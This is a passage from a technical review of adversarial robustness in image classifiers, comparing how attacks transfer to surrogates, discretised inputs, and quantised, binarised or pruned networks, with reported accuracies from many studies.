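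Transfer also depends on the type of attack. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) made adversarial examples for an ensemble of decision trees and tested them on language models that classify network traffic. Attacks that estimate a gradient or follow the model's scores transferred better than a greedy attack that changes one feature at a time. This gap shrank as the ensemble and the language model agreed on more inputs, which is what fidelity measures.

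### Controls that separate the explanations

Suppose a surrogate correctly classifies 60% of the adversarial examples that fooled its original network. Lost information, discretisation or weak transfer could each produce that result. The following tests can distinguish these causes if they use only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a poor surrogate's ordinary mistakes would be counted as effects of the attack.

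One can compare the surrogate with a second network, trained from scratch to the same accuracy and given the same adversarial examples. If the surrogate gets 60% of them right and the second network does too, being a different model is enough to explain the surrogate's score. If the second network gets only 30%, something about the surrogate helped, though this may only be that its gradient points further away from the original's. If the second network gets 90%, the surrogate shares more of the original's weaknesses than an unrelated model does, as one would expect of a faithful copy. It is better to train several such networks, because transfer varies a good deal from pair to pair.

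Random noise can move every pixel up or down by ε, the same amount as FGSM. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed gradient is typically around 1/√n, or 0.036 for an MNIST image, so noise should do very little to a model with a smooth output. Goodfellow (2017) made the same point in a talk, under the heading "Adversarial examples are not noise", with maps of how a classifier's answers change along random directions.

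If noise hurts the surrogate about as much as the transferred examples do, then the surrogate is fragile to changes of any kind, and its errors have nothing to do with the original's gradient. The random forest with a threshold at 0.002 could well fail in this way. Withstanding noise is not evidence that a surrogate is robust, because most networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples withstand it too.

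Some attacks stop as soon as the original model gives a wrong answer. Others keep changing the input, up to the allowed limit, to make the model as confident as possible in that answer. Demontis and colleagues use the second type because its examples transfer better. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) recommends testing defences with high-confidence examples and uses them against distilled networks, which learn from another network's outputs.

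The tester can raise the confidence or the budget step by step and measure the surrogate's score each time. In the experiment with 8s and 9s, the network's examples fooled the SVM with the weak penalty on 20% of images at a budget of 1, 65% at 2 and 99% at 5. If a surrogate's score falls like this, the examples in the first test were too weak. If the score stays high while the original is wrong by a growing margin, the surrogate can't be a close copy at those images, by the 2δ argument. It may then be robust, or its gradient may point in a different direction, but this test can't distinguish the two.

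In a direct attack, the tester attacks the surrogate and the original separately, with the same budget and equal effort. If the surrogate does no better than the original, it is no harder to fool, whatever its score on transferred examples. If it does better, the gain may be real, but the tester first has to rule out gradient masking by using an attack that needs no gradients.

One such attack trains a substitute on the surrogate's outputs. Papernot and colleagues did this to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, without knowing its inner workings. They obtained 800 labels from it, trained a logistic regression substitute on them, and made FGSM examples with ε = 0.3. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them. A similar classifier hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. When they retrained the Google classifier with adversarial examples added to its training data, examples made with a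 new substitute still fooled it 94.2% of the time.

An attack made through a substitute can fail for reasons unrelated to the target's robustness. Substitute networks matched the labels of most of the 2016 models on 77% to 83% of test images, but those of the decision tree on only 48%. If an attack on a tree through such a poor copy fails, that is little evidence that the tree is robust. Other attacks search using only the model's outputs, as in the reactor study, and exact methods can find the smallest change that fools a tree. If gradient attacks fail on a surrogate but a search succeeds, the surrogate's gradients were masked. If every attack fails at the usual budget, the tester should raise the budget until one succeeds, to confirm that the attacks work.

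**Examples that fool both.** An attacker can also raise the two models' losses together, by stepping along the sum of their gradients after scaling each to length one. To first order, each model then suffers a fraction of the effect of a direct attack equal to

√((1 + cos θ) / 2)

The gradients of the network and the SVM above have a cosine of 0.26, so a joint attack keeps 79% of the effect that a direct attack would have on each model. If the gradients were at right angles, nothing would transfer to first order, but the joint attack would still keep 71%. A budget 41% larger would make up the difference.

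If adversarial examples that fool both the surrogate and the network are about as easy to find as ones that fool the network alone, running the two side by side adds little protection. If they are rare but each model is easy to fool by itself, comparing the two answers could help detect attacks, even though the surrogate is not robust. The reactor study suggests that an ensemble of different designs would be naturally robust, because an input made for one design rarely fools the others. The formula is a reason to doubt this, since an attacker who knows about the ensemble would not target only one member.

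## Discretised inputs, from thermometer encoding to interval abstraction

A surrogate usually differs from its network in many ways, so the effect of discretisation alone is hard to measure. Rounding the pixel values before they enter an ordinary network isolates that effect. The rounded model is a very simple surrogate, and several groups have attacked such models directly.

### One pixel in ten bits

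Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the value is above k/10. A value of 0.66 is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. (The original paper fills the row from the other end.)

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.691 doesn't change its code, so the network receives the same input. But raising a pixel from 0.68 to 0.711 switches on a seventh bit.

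Thermometer encoding is meant to make the network less linear, following the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. A network that receives a pixel as one number multiplies it by one weight, so the result changes steadily with brightness. With a separate weight for every bit, the network can treat neighbouring levels quite differently. The encoding isn't meant to discard information. An earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* points out that 256 levels would preserve everything in an ordinary image and still change the model.

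On CIFAR-10, with 16 levels and adversarial training, the encoded network's reported accuracy under direct attack was 79.16% at ε = 0.031, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier result. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was still 50%.

Buckman et al. attacked their own models through the codes instead of the pixels, because the encoding blocks the gradient. Their attack lets each pixel be a mixture of several levels, moves the mixture in the direction that raises the loss, and then picks a single level.

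This direct attack seemed too weak. It left the encoded network with about 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding cut its accuracy to 67%.

### Giving the staircase a slope

Athalye and colleagues found a better attack. They kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer, but replaced it with a ramp when computing the gradient. For bit k of a value x, with l levels, the ramp is

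τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding each ramp up to a whole number gives the real bit. (The paper rounds down, which must be a slip.) For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the ramps are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. A ramp has slope 1 where its bit is on and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker's gradient for this pixel is the sum of the network's gradients at the six bits that are on.

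This guide is crude because it leaves out the seventh bit, which an upward push would switch on. Many small steps make up for this, as long as the attacker checks each one against the real encoding. Using the ramp to compute the network's outputs as well made the attack many times less effective.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031:

| Model | Attack on the codes | Attack with the ramp |
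|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% (ordinary PGD) |

**Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection.** Accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half the budget. With adversarial training, the encoded network did worse than a network with adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained on examples from the weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the stronger one. The encoding itself may not have caused the worse result.

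The 67% accuracy on transferred examples had shown that the first attack was too weak. A good direct attack reduced accuracy to less than half of that.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, also defeated thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10, without knowing that the model used it. They fed the model copies of each image with different amounts of random noise, recorded its scores, and trained a substitute to reproduce them. The noise pushes some pixel values over the edge of a bin. Averaged over many copies, the encoding's steps approximate a slope, which a smooth substitute can learn.

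### How much of a push gets through

A short calculation suggests why rounding protects so little. Suppose the levels are 0.1 wide, the pixel values are spread evenly, and the attack raises a value by 0.031. The value changes level only if it started within 0.031 of the next edge, which has a probability of 0.031/0.1 = 0.31. If it does change level, the network sees it jump by the full 0.1. The average shift is

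0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.031

The average change equals the attacker's perturbation ε, whatever the width w of the levels, because a fraction ε/w of the values jump by w. With 16 levels, about half the values would jump by 0.0625 each.

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. After rounding, the attack moves about 950 of them to another level and leaves the rest unchanged. Its effect on a linear model with equal weights depends on the total shift, which is about 95 with or without rounding. Chance makes the total vary by only about 3, because so many values contribute. Rounding therefore erases more than two thirds of the individual changes but barely changes their combined effect.

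An attacker can also change only the values nearest an edge. About 307 of the 3,072 values lie within 0.01 below an edge. Pushing them over it takes an average change of 0.005 each, which rounding turns into a change of 0.1, twenty times larger. This helps the attacker most when the budget limits the total change to the image instead of the largest change to any value.

Rounding can still spoil an attack on the original network. With levels 0.1 wide, it changes a value by up to 0.05 even in an unattacked image, more than the attacker's 0.031. A gradient computed on the unrounded image may not suit the rounded one, so a transferred example may fail. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient on the rounded image, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat colour rounding on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

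The calculation treats the network as linear, so it needs checking against real networks. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded each colour value to the nearest of a few levels and attacked using a smooth approximation of the rounding. They tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network before and after retraining it on rounded images. The attack budget was ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

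| Levels per colour | Same network, clean | Same network, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | not applicable | not applicable |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |

Rounding did help at this small budget, especially after retraining, so the linear calculation doesn't fully account for its effect. But the larger gains came with a substantial drop in clean accuracy. For an adversarially trained network, rounding made almost no difference at the usual budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 45.50% without rounding and at best 47.20% with it.

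Chen and colleagues also fitted the levels to the data, placing them at the most common colours. With 300 such colours, the ordinary network was only 7.6% accurate under attack.

They illustrate the difficulty using single-pixel images. In their example, the brightness scale is divided into narrow bands that alternate between two classes. If brightness is rounded to far fewer levels than there are bands, each level covers bands of both classes, and no classifier can tell them apart. If there are about as many levels as bands, the levels are so narrow that a small change in brightness can move the pixel from one to another. An ordinary network's decisions are similarly fragmented near most images, so rounding coarse enough to stop the attack also removes distinctions the network needs.

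### Why thresholding works on MNIST

Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, not evenly spread in value as the calculation assumed. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. They set every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. This moves the image to the nearest point of a lattice, here the set of all purely black-and-white images.

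With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across the threshold only if it starts between about 0.2 and 0.8. Going by the figures above, only 7.5% of MNIST pixels do, or 59 of 784. Chen and colleagues give a similar figure of 47 for the median image. Even if all 59 crossed in the harmful direction, the average shift across all pixels would be 0.075, a quarter of the 0.3 that an attacker could apply without the threshold.

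Eykholt and colleagues measured how much this improves robustness by attacking with 100 steps of PGD and 20 random starts. For the thresholded network with adversarial training, they also approximated the threshold's gradient.

| Model | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.3 | Attacked, ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 98.93% | 74.64% | 64.11% |
| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 89.72% | 34.88% |
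| Both | 99.29% | 91% | 87.13% |

An ordinary network without thresholding scored 0% at ε = 0.3. Chen and colleagues also put a threshold in front of an ordinary network and measured 75.39% under an attack that used a smooth approximation. The close agreement makes it unlikely that gradient masking explains the gain. In the last column, adversarial training at ε = 0.3 gave much less protection just beyond that budget, while thresholding lost its effect more slowly.

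The benefit doesn't extend far beyond MNIST. Fashion-MNIST images are the same size but show clothes in many shades of grey. At ε = 0.1, a threshold raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.07% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. In front of an adversarially trained network, the threshold lowered accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%.

MNIST is therefore a poor test of general claims about discretisation or lost information. *Spartan Networks* (Menet, Gagnon and colleagues, 2018) trained a layer to pass on as little information as possible while the rest of the network learned to classify the image. The resulting networks were more robust than unprotected ones and slightly less accurate, but they were tested only on MNIST, where a fixed threshold already helps a lot. The rules extracted from an MNIST network may not have the same advantage,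 since their thresholds apply to hidden units, which need not cluster at two extremes as the pixels do.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried a coarser feature on traffic signs. Their program labels each pixel red, blue or yellow and takes a weighted vote to find the sign's main colour. They attacked an ordinary classifier to make it mistake stop signs for blue or yellow signs. Among the examples that fooled the classifier, the colour program still returned red for 93.53% of those with blue targets and 95.33% of those with yellow ones. But when they used the same budget to search for changes that would alter the program's output, it still returned red for only about 75% of the stop signs, so the transferred examples had again overstated its robustness.

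### Proofs for rounded images

Rounding has one clear advantage over ordinary inputs, which is that it leaves a finite number of possible images, so one can sometimes check them all. Chen and colleagues listed the levels that each pixel of an image could reach within the budget and ran the network on every combination. If the network was right every time, no attack within the budget could succeed on that image.

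If only ten pixels can change, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check, but with 47 there are about 140 trillion, which is too many. At ε = 0.1, this method proved that the thresholded MNIST model was right throughout the perturbation ball for 96.43% of the test images, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier proof method. At ε = 0.3, it skipped any image with more than 2²⁵ combinations and proved only 4.31% of the images robust. The adversarially trained network with thresholding kept about 97% accuracy under the paper's attacks, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 4.31% and about 97%.

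Eykholt and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose that in a set of clean inputs, any two from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and that the classifier replaces each new input with the nearest clean one before classifying it. An attacked input is at most ε from the clean input it came from, so it is also at most ε from its nearest clean input. By the triangle inequality, those two clean inputs are at most 2ε apart, so they belong to the same class. A classifier that gets every clean input right therefore gets every attacked one right too.

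Nobody has a complete set of clean inputs, so Eykholt and colleagues used the black-and-white lattice instead. The theorem doesn't cover their MNIST network, because the nearest lattice point can change when a grey pixel crosses the threshold.

### Training on intervals

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, tried to build such a guarantee into training. They divide the brightness scale into intervals at least 2ε wide. For each pixel, the network receives the lower and upper ends of its interval, and it trains on these two numbers from the start. If the attacker could not move any pixel out of its interval, the network would receive the same input and give the same answer whatever the attacker did.

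The reported accuracies are remarkable. The paper gives verified errors, meaning the share of test images without a proof of robustness. Subtracting these from 100% gives the following figures for the largest network, next to the best of the competing methods:

| Dataset and budget | Interval training | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.48% | 97.71% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 99.23% | 89.52% |
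| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 86.19% | 51.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 86.12% | 29.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 85.88% | 21.97% |

On paper, this is what thermometer encoding lacked, a model trained for its discretised inputs together with a proof that covers any attack. **But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who pushes a pixel into the next interval.**

With intervals 0.1 wide, ε = 0.031 and a clean value of 0.69, the attacker's range runs from 0.659 to 0.721 and overlaps two intervals. The method assigns the range to the interval with the larger overlap, here 0.6 to 0.7. Except in ties, this is the interval that contains the clean value, because the range is centred on that value. The verification then runs the network only on that interval.

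An attacker would submit 0.721. The classifier doesn't have access to the clean value, so it draws a new range around 0.721 and assigns it to the interval from 0.7 to 0.8. The network then receives an input that the verification didn't cover.

The paper's results are consistent with this reading. For the largest network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error is 13.88% and the clean accuracy is 86.12%, which add up to 100%. The same holds in essentially every other row, so the "verified" accuracy is just the clean accuracy. That explains why the verified accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows from 2/255 to 16/255.

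The gap affects many pixels. If the intervals are exactly 2ε wide, every value inside the scale is within ε of an edge, so an attacker can push each one into a neighbouring interval. If they are 4ε wide, the attacker can still do this to half the values, if the values are evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues report no attacks on their networks, so the true robust accuracy is unknown.

Chen and colleagues' check does include the neighbouring levels, which is why its results fall so steeply as the budget grows. Repeating it on CIFAR-10 would be infeasible. With levels 0.1 wide and ε = 0.031, about 62% of the values, or roughly 1,900, could move to a neighbouring level, giving 2¹⁹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

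### Weak attacks on rounded images

Researchers have continued to report large gains from discretisation since 2018. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with four levels per colour. Without adversarial training, it kept about 79% accuracy under attacks of both 8/255 and 16/255, against 82% on clean images. But they used only FGSM, a single-step attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a many-step attack of just 2/255 cut the accuracy of retrained networks to 46% with two levels and 28% with eight.

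Doubling the budget also did no further damage, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a failing attack. The rounding of the images may explain this. Each of the four levels is 64 brightness steps wide, and the rounding puts every value in the middle, 32 steps from either edge. If the attack started from the rounded image and the model rounded the result again, the second rounding would erase a change of 8 or 16 steps. With adversarial training, accuracy was 82.7% at both budgets and then dropped to 43.9% at 32/255, where the values would begin to reach an edge. Values in real images can lie anywhere within a level, so a real attacker wouldn't face this obstacle.

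Some recent defences rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) combines quantisation with a detector for adversarial inputs, and assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence except one fixed string of bits, which the attacker has to treat as randomly drawn. Such a test provides little evidence about a surrogate meant to be readable, since that surrogate would have no secret part.

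In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) dithered images, optionally blurred them, and then passed them to DINOv2, a large image network that they left unchanged. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, so that the average brightness of an area stays about right. Printers use the same method to make grey out of black dots.

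They compared an attacker who ignores the defence with one who allows for rounding. Both used an attack that averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, so that the perturbation survives processing. With ε = 3/255, the accuracies in one classification task were:

| Processing | Clean | Attacker ignores defence | Attacker allows for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | not applicable |
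| Dithering, 5 levels | 94.23% | 33.29% | 25.95% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

These results look far better than those for thermometer encoding, but the budget is less than half as large. Blurring alone does almost as well as dithering, so the effect doesn't require discrete levels.

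The informed attack is probably too weak to show whether the defence works. The attacker rounds the image at some steps and treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. In the setting that rounds at every step, this attack left even the undefended network with 91.61% accuracy, whereas an attack that ignored the rounding had cut that to 0.39%.

The figures in the table come from a setting that rounds at about half the steps, and there are doubts about this setting too. Against three-level dithering with blur, an attacker who also used three levels left the model with 81.00% accuracy, which was higher than its accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defence. The attack also appears not to account for the blur, although blurring is smooth and has an exact gradient. A stronger test would use the defender's own dithering and blur at every step and approximate only the gradient of the rounding,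 as in the attack that defeated thermometer encoding.

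## Quantised and pruned copies of a network

The networks in the last section received rounded images but otherwise computed as usual. Engineers more often round the numbers inside a network so that it can run on phones and sensors, which have little memory and power. These compressed copies are the surrogates closest to their originals, so one would expect them to share the originals' weaknesses. They are a good test of whether removing detail from a network removes its vulnerability.

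Quantisation stores the weights, and usually the activations too, in a few bits each instead of the standard 32. With three bits for the fraction, every number must be a multiple of 1/8, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.375. In a binarised network, nearly all weights and activations are either +1 or −1. Pruning sets the least important weights, typically the smallest, to zero. Engineers then usually retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that removed eight ninths of AlexNet's weights this way.

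### One input at several precisions

More bits make a copy more exact, so one might expect its robustness to approach the original's steadily. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give a counterexample with only seven neurons. The network computes one of its two class scores in three steps. It halves the input, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 3/2. After each step, the quantised copy cuts off whatever doesn't fit into its fractional bits. For an input of 1.5, this gives:

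| Fractional bits | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The exact score is 0.375, so the score is too high with one bit and too low with two. All three copies still classify 1.5 correctly, but an attacker who may change that input by up to 1 can fool only the two-bit copy, for instance by changing it to 2.5. If the input is 4.5 and the attacker may change it by up to 2, the two-bit copy is safe and the other two are vulnerable.

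To see whether this happens in a trained network, Giacobbe and colleagues needed an attack that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They used an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. They wrote every multiplication, addition and rounding step of the copy as conditions on bit strings, then required the input to lie in the perturbation ball and the copy's answer to be wrong. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the copy is robust at that image.

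The long sums caused most of the difficulty. When the conditions added one term at a time, the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every copy with more than six bits. Repeatedly splitting each sum into halves made the checks feasible, and the median time per image was 18 minutes at six bits and about nine hours at ten.

They tested an MNIST network with 890 neurons and allowed changes of only one or two brightness levels out of 255. Converted from percentages, the results for the 244 images that every method could finish are:

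| Total bits | Correct on clean images | Of these, attackable | Attackable, but missed by a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 179 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 224 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 225 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 230 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 233 | 10 | 0 |
| Original network | 231 | 8 | 0 |

The number of attackable images rose and fell with no clear trend as the number of bits changed. The differences were small enough to be chance, but which images were attackable also changed. Some were safe at seven bits and attackable at nine and ten. Rounding to six bits greatly reduced clean accuracy and gave no visible protection.

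A tester who used only repeated FGSM would have thought the coarser copies more robust than they were (last column). The attack found every attackable image for the original and the ten-bit copy, but missed between a quarter and a third of them at lower precisions. This assumes that all its misses were on images the copy classified correctly before the attack.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

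Rounding activations ought to erase small disturbances, at least if they stay small. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that it made a CIFAR-10 network easier to fool. They rounded the activations to different numbers of bits and attacked each version directly, using FGSM with a budget of 8/255:

| Bits per activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
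| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

With five bits, the network was as accurate as before on clean images but nine points worse under attack.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the first layer's activations on clean and attacked images. Rounding to three bits reduced this distance when the attack budget was below about three brightness levels and increased it above that. The distance also grew from layer to layer, faster with fewer bits. A disturbance small enough for rounding to suppress in early layers may therefore grow large enough for rounding to amplify in later ones.

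The last section's calculation shows how rounding can amplify a disturbance. Suppose 100 evenly spread activations each shift by 0.03, for a Euclidean distance of 0.3. If the levels are 0.1 apart, about 30 activations jump by 0.1 and the others don't move. The total shift is still 3, but the distance rises to 0.55. By this calculation, rounding should increase the distance even for the smallest budgets. It didn't, probably because real activations are unevenly spread, with many at exactly zero.

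Defensive Quantization adds a penalty during training to stop differences between inputs from growing as they pass through the network. The penalty keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, close to 1. These factors multiply, so 28 layers that each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2 could together stretch it by a factor of up to 165.

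With the strongest penalty in the main comparison, accuracy under FGSM rose to 51.8% at five bits and 51.3% at one bit. The same penalty raised the unrounded network's accuracy to 49.1%, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain and rounding for two or three points.

Even this gain largely disappears under PGD, a stronger attack. At the same budget of 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of the one-bit network with the penalty to 4%, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. On PGD examples made for a separate network, the one-bit network with the penalty was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 50% compared with 64%.

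Lin and colleagues also repeated an earlier defence that rounds activations to two bits after a tanh function. With adversarial training, the rounded network kept 71.0% accuracy under direct PGD but only 61.6% on transferred examples. The unrounded network scored lower under direct PGD, at 50.5%, but higher on transferred examples, at 65.6%. The rounded network did worse on transferred examples than under direct attack, which suggests gradient masking.

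### Networks of plus and minus ones

Binarised networks first looked like the best case for discretisation. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, trained them on MNIST from scratch, so they weren't copies of a particular network. These are the accuracies of the largest versions under FGSM with ε = 0.3:

| Network | Direct attack | Examples from an attacker's substitute |
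|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with scaled activations | 16% | 54% |

The plain binarised network was by far the best under direct attack but by far the worst on transferred examples. Galloway and colleagues attribute its apparent resistance to gradient masking. Weights of ±1 are much larger than ordinary ones, and in a smaller version of the network they made the class scores about four times as large. When the top score leads by 10, the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.00005, but a lead of 40 reduces that to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The gradient of the loss shrinks along with that probability, until it can be smaller than the computer's rounding errors. Multiplying the activations by a small constant fixes this, and the advantage under direct attack then disappears.

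The binarised networks still had some resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which takes many steps to find a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. The attack reduced the accuracy of nearly all the full-precision networks to zero within 100 steps, while the largest binarised network still had 19% accuracy after 1,000. A version that redrew some of its binary weights at random on every run had 38%.

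Because the weights keep changing, each step of the attack works on a slightly different network. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the weights. The random networks also looked much less robust on transferred examples. After adversarial training, the smallest one got 56% of them right, compared with 96% for a full-precision network of the same size.

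Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, attacked binarised networks without using gradients. A binarised network's output is flat between jumps, so FGSM, which needs gradients, has to use a smooth approximation of the network. They varied one input of a small network with three hidden layers and found that the approximation's scores differed greatly from the real ones. A similar approximation worked well against thermometer encoding, where it replaced only a single rounding step at the input rather than one in every hidden layer.

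Their method, IProp, works backwards from the output. Each neuron in the last hidden layer is +1 or −1, and so is its weight to each class. A neuron with the same weight to the current class and the target class doesn't affect which of the two wins. If the weights differ, flipping it from the value that favours the current class shifts the gap between the two scores by 4, so overcoming a lead of 20 takes six flips.

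IProp picks a few neurons to flip and uses an integer-programming solver to find activations in the layer below that would flip them. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, where it looks for a change within the perturbation budget. It then runs the altered image through the real network and keeps it only if the change moves the output closer to the target class.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, IProp beat repeated FGSM for nearly every network and budget. An exact search over the whole network is stronger but soon becomes too slow as networks grow. With ε = 0.01, it took an average of 27 seconds for two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for two layers of 200.

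*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) translates an entire binarised network into a logical formula. A binarised neuron is on when at least a certain number of its inputs match the signs of their weights. This is an M-of-N rule, so a binarised network consists of layers of the same kind of rule that Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted. A solver could attack extracted rules in the same way, but it would also have to handle the continuous layers beneath them.

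The solver looked for adversarial examples for 200 correctly classified digits on photographic backgrounds. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, it found them for 53 images and proved that none existed for 138. With three levels, it found them for 98 and ruled them out for only 21, leaving 81 undecided after five minutes each. Three levels is far less than the roughly 77 that ε = 0.3 allows, though these images are harder to classify than plain digits.

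Later work has refined both approaches. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) lists several newer encodings. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) has the solver produce a proof that another program can check, because verification tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in competitions.

### Transfer between a network and its copy

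If compression leaves a network's weak spots in place, adversarial examples should transfer from the network to its compressed copy and back. Zhao and colleagues tested this with networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and attacked them with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Of the resulting adversarial examples, 7% transferred between the MNIST networks and 60% between the CIFAR-10 networks.

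Adversarial examples transferred well between an original and a lightly pruned copy, and quantisation made almost no difference above eight bits. At four bits, transfer was somewhat weaker in both directions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to clipping. With only one bit for the whole-number part, large weights and activations are all cut to the same maximum, so an attacker can't push one activation far above the others. DeepFool also worked poorly when attacking quantised networks directly, because its changes were often too small to move a value to the next quantisation level.

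Their results for heavily pruned networks are less clear, because the detailed results show that examples made on these networks no longer fool the original, but the conclusion describes the examples as effective.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, give exact figures in both directions, for networks that read brain signals and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They measure how well an attack transfers with a ratio:

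TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on transferred examples) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that a transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. For one of the two designs, EEGNet, the results were:

| Version | Clean | Direct PGD | TE, original to copy | TE, copy to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 22.8% | | |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.963 | 0.928 |
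| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Neither copy was meaningfully harder to fool than the original. Testing them only on adversarial examples transferred from the original would have overestimated their accuracy under attack by about 1.3 points for the pruned copy and about 0.2 for the 8-bit copy. These errors are small because the copies are so close to the original.

Pruning changed the gradient's direction a little. The cosine between the original network's gradient and the copy's was 0.921 after pruning and 0.998 after quantisation. The lower cosine after pruning is consistent with the weaker transfer, and the second design showed the same pattern.

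Such tests can also be misread when a copy is barely more accurate than guessing before the attack. The accuracy of one copy with 70% of its weights removed fell only from 26.0% to 24.0% under attack. But guessing among four classes gives 25%, so the small drop does not show that the copy is hard to fool.

Other recent results broadly agree. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) used an attacker's substitute model to create adversarial examples that fool 8-bit networks on small devices. It found that these examples transferred about equally well to full-precision networks, but it also describes the attack as weaker on those networks.

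*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that two-bit and four-bit networks were more accurate than the 32-bit one under small perturbations, but their accuracy fell faster as the perturbations grew. The paper partly attributes the advantage to distorted gradients, which suggests gradient masking. Adversarial patches, which drastically change one region of an image, still worked on the low-bit networks when they were made using the 32-bit one.

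### When pruning might help or hurt

The evidence on pruning is more mixed. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that some experiments contradict each other. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), heavily pruned networks were substantially more robust to PGD attacks than dense ones. The method removes weights that respond to differences between kinds of image, and the paper suggests that attacks may exploit the same weights. Because the method chooses these weights with a regularised mask, some of the benefit may come from how it trains the network rather than from having fewer weights.

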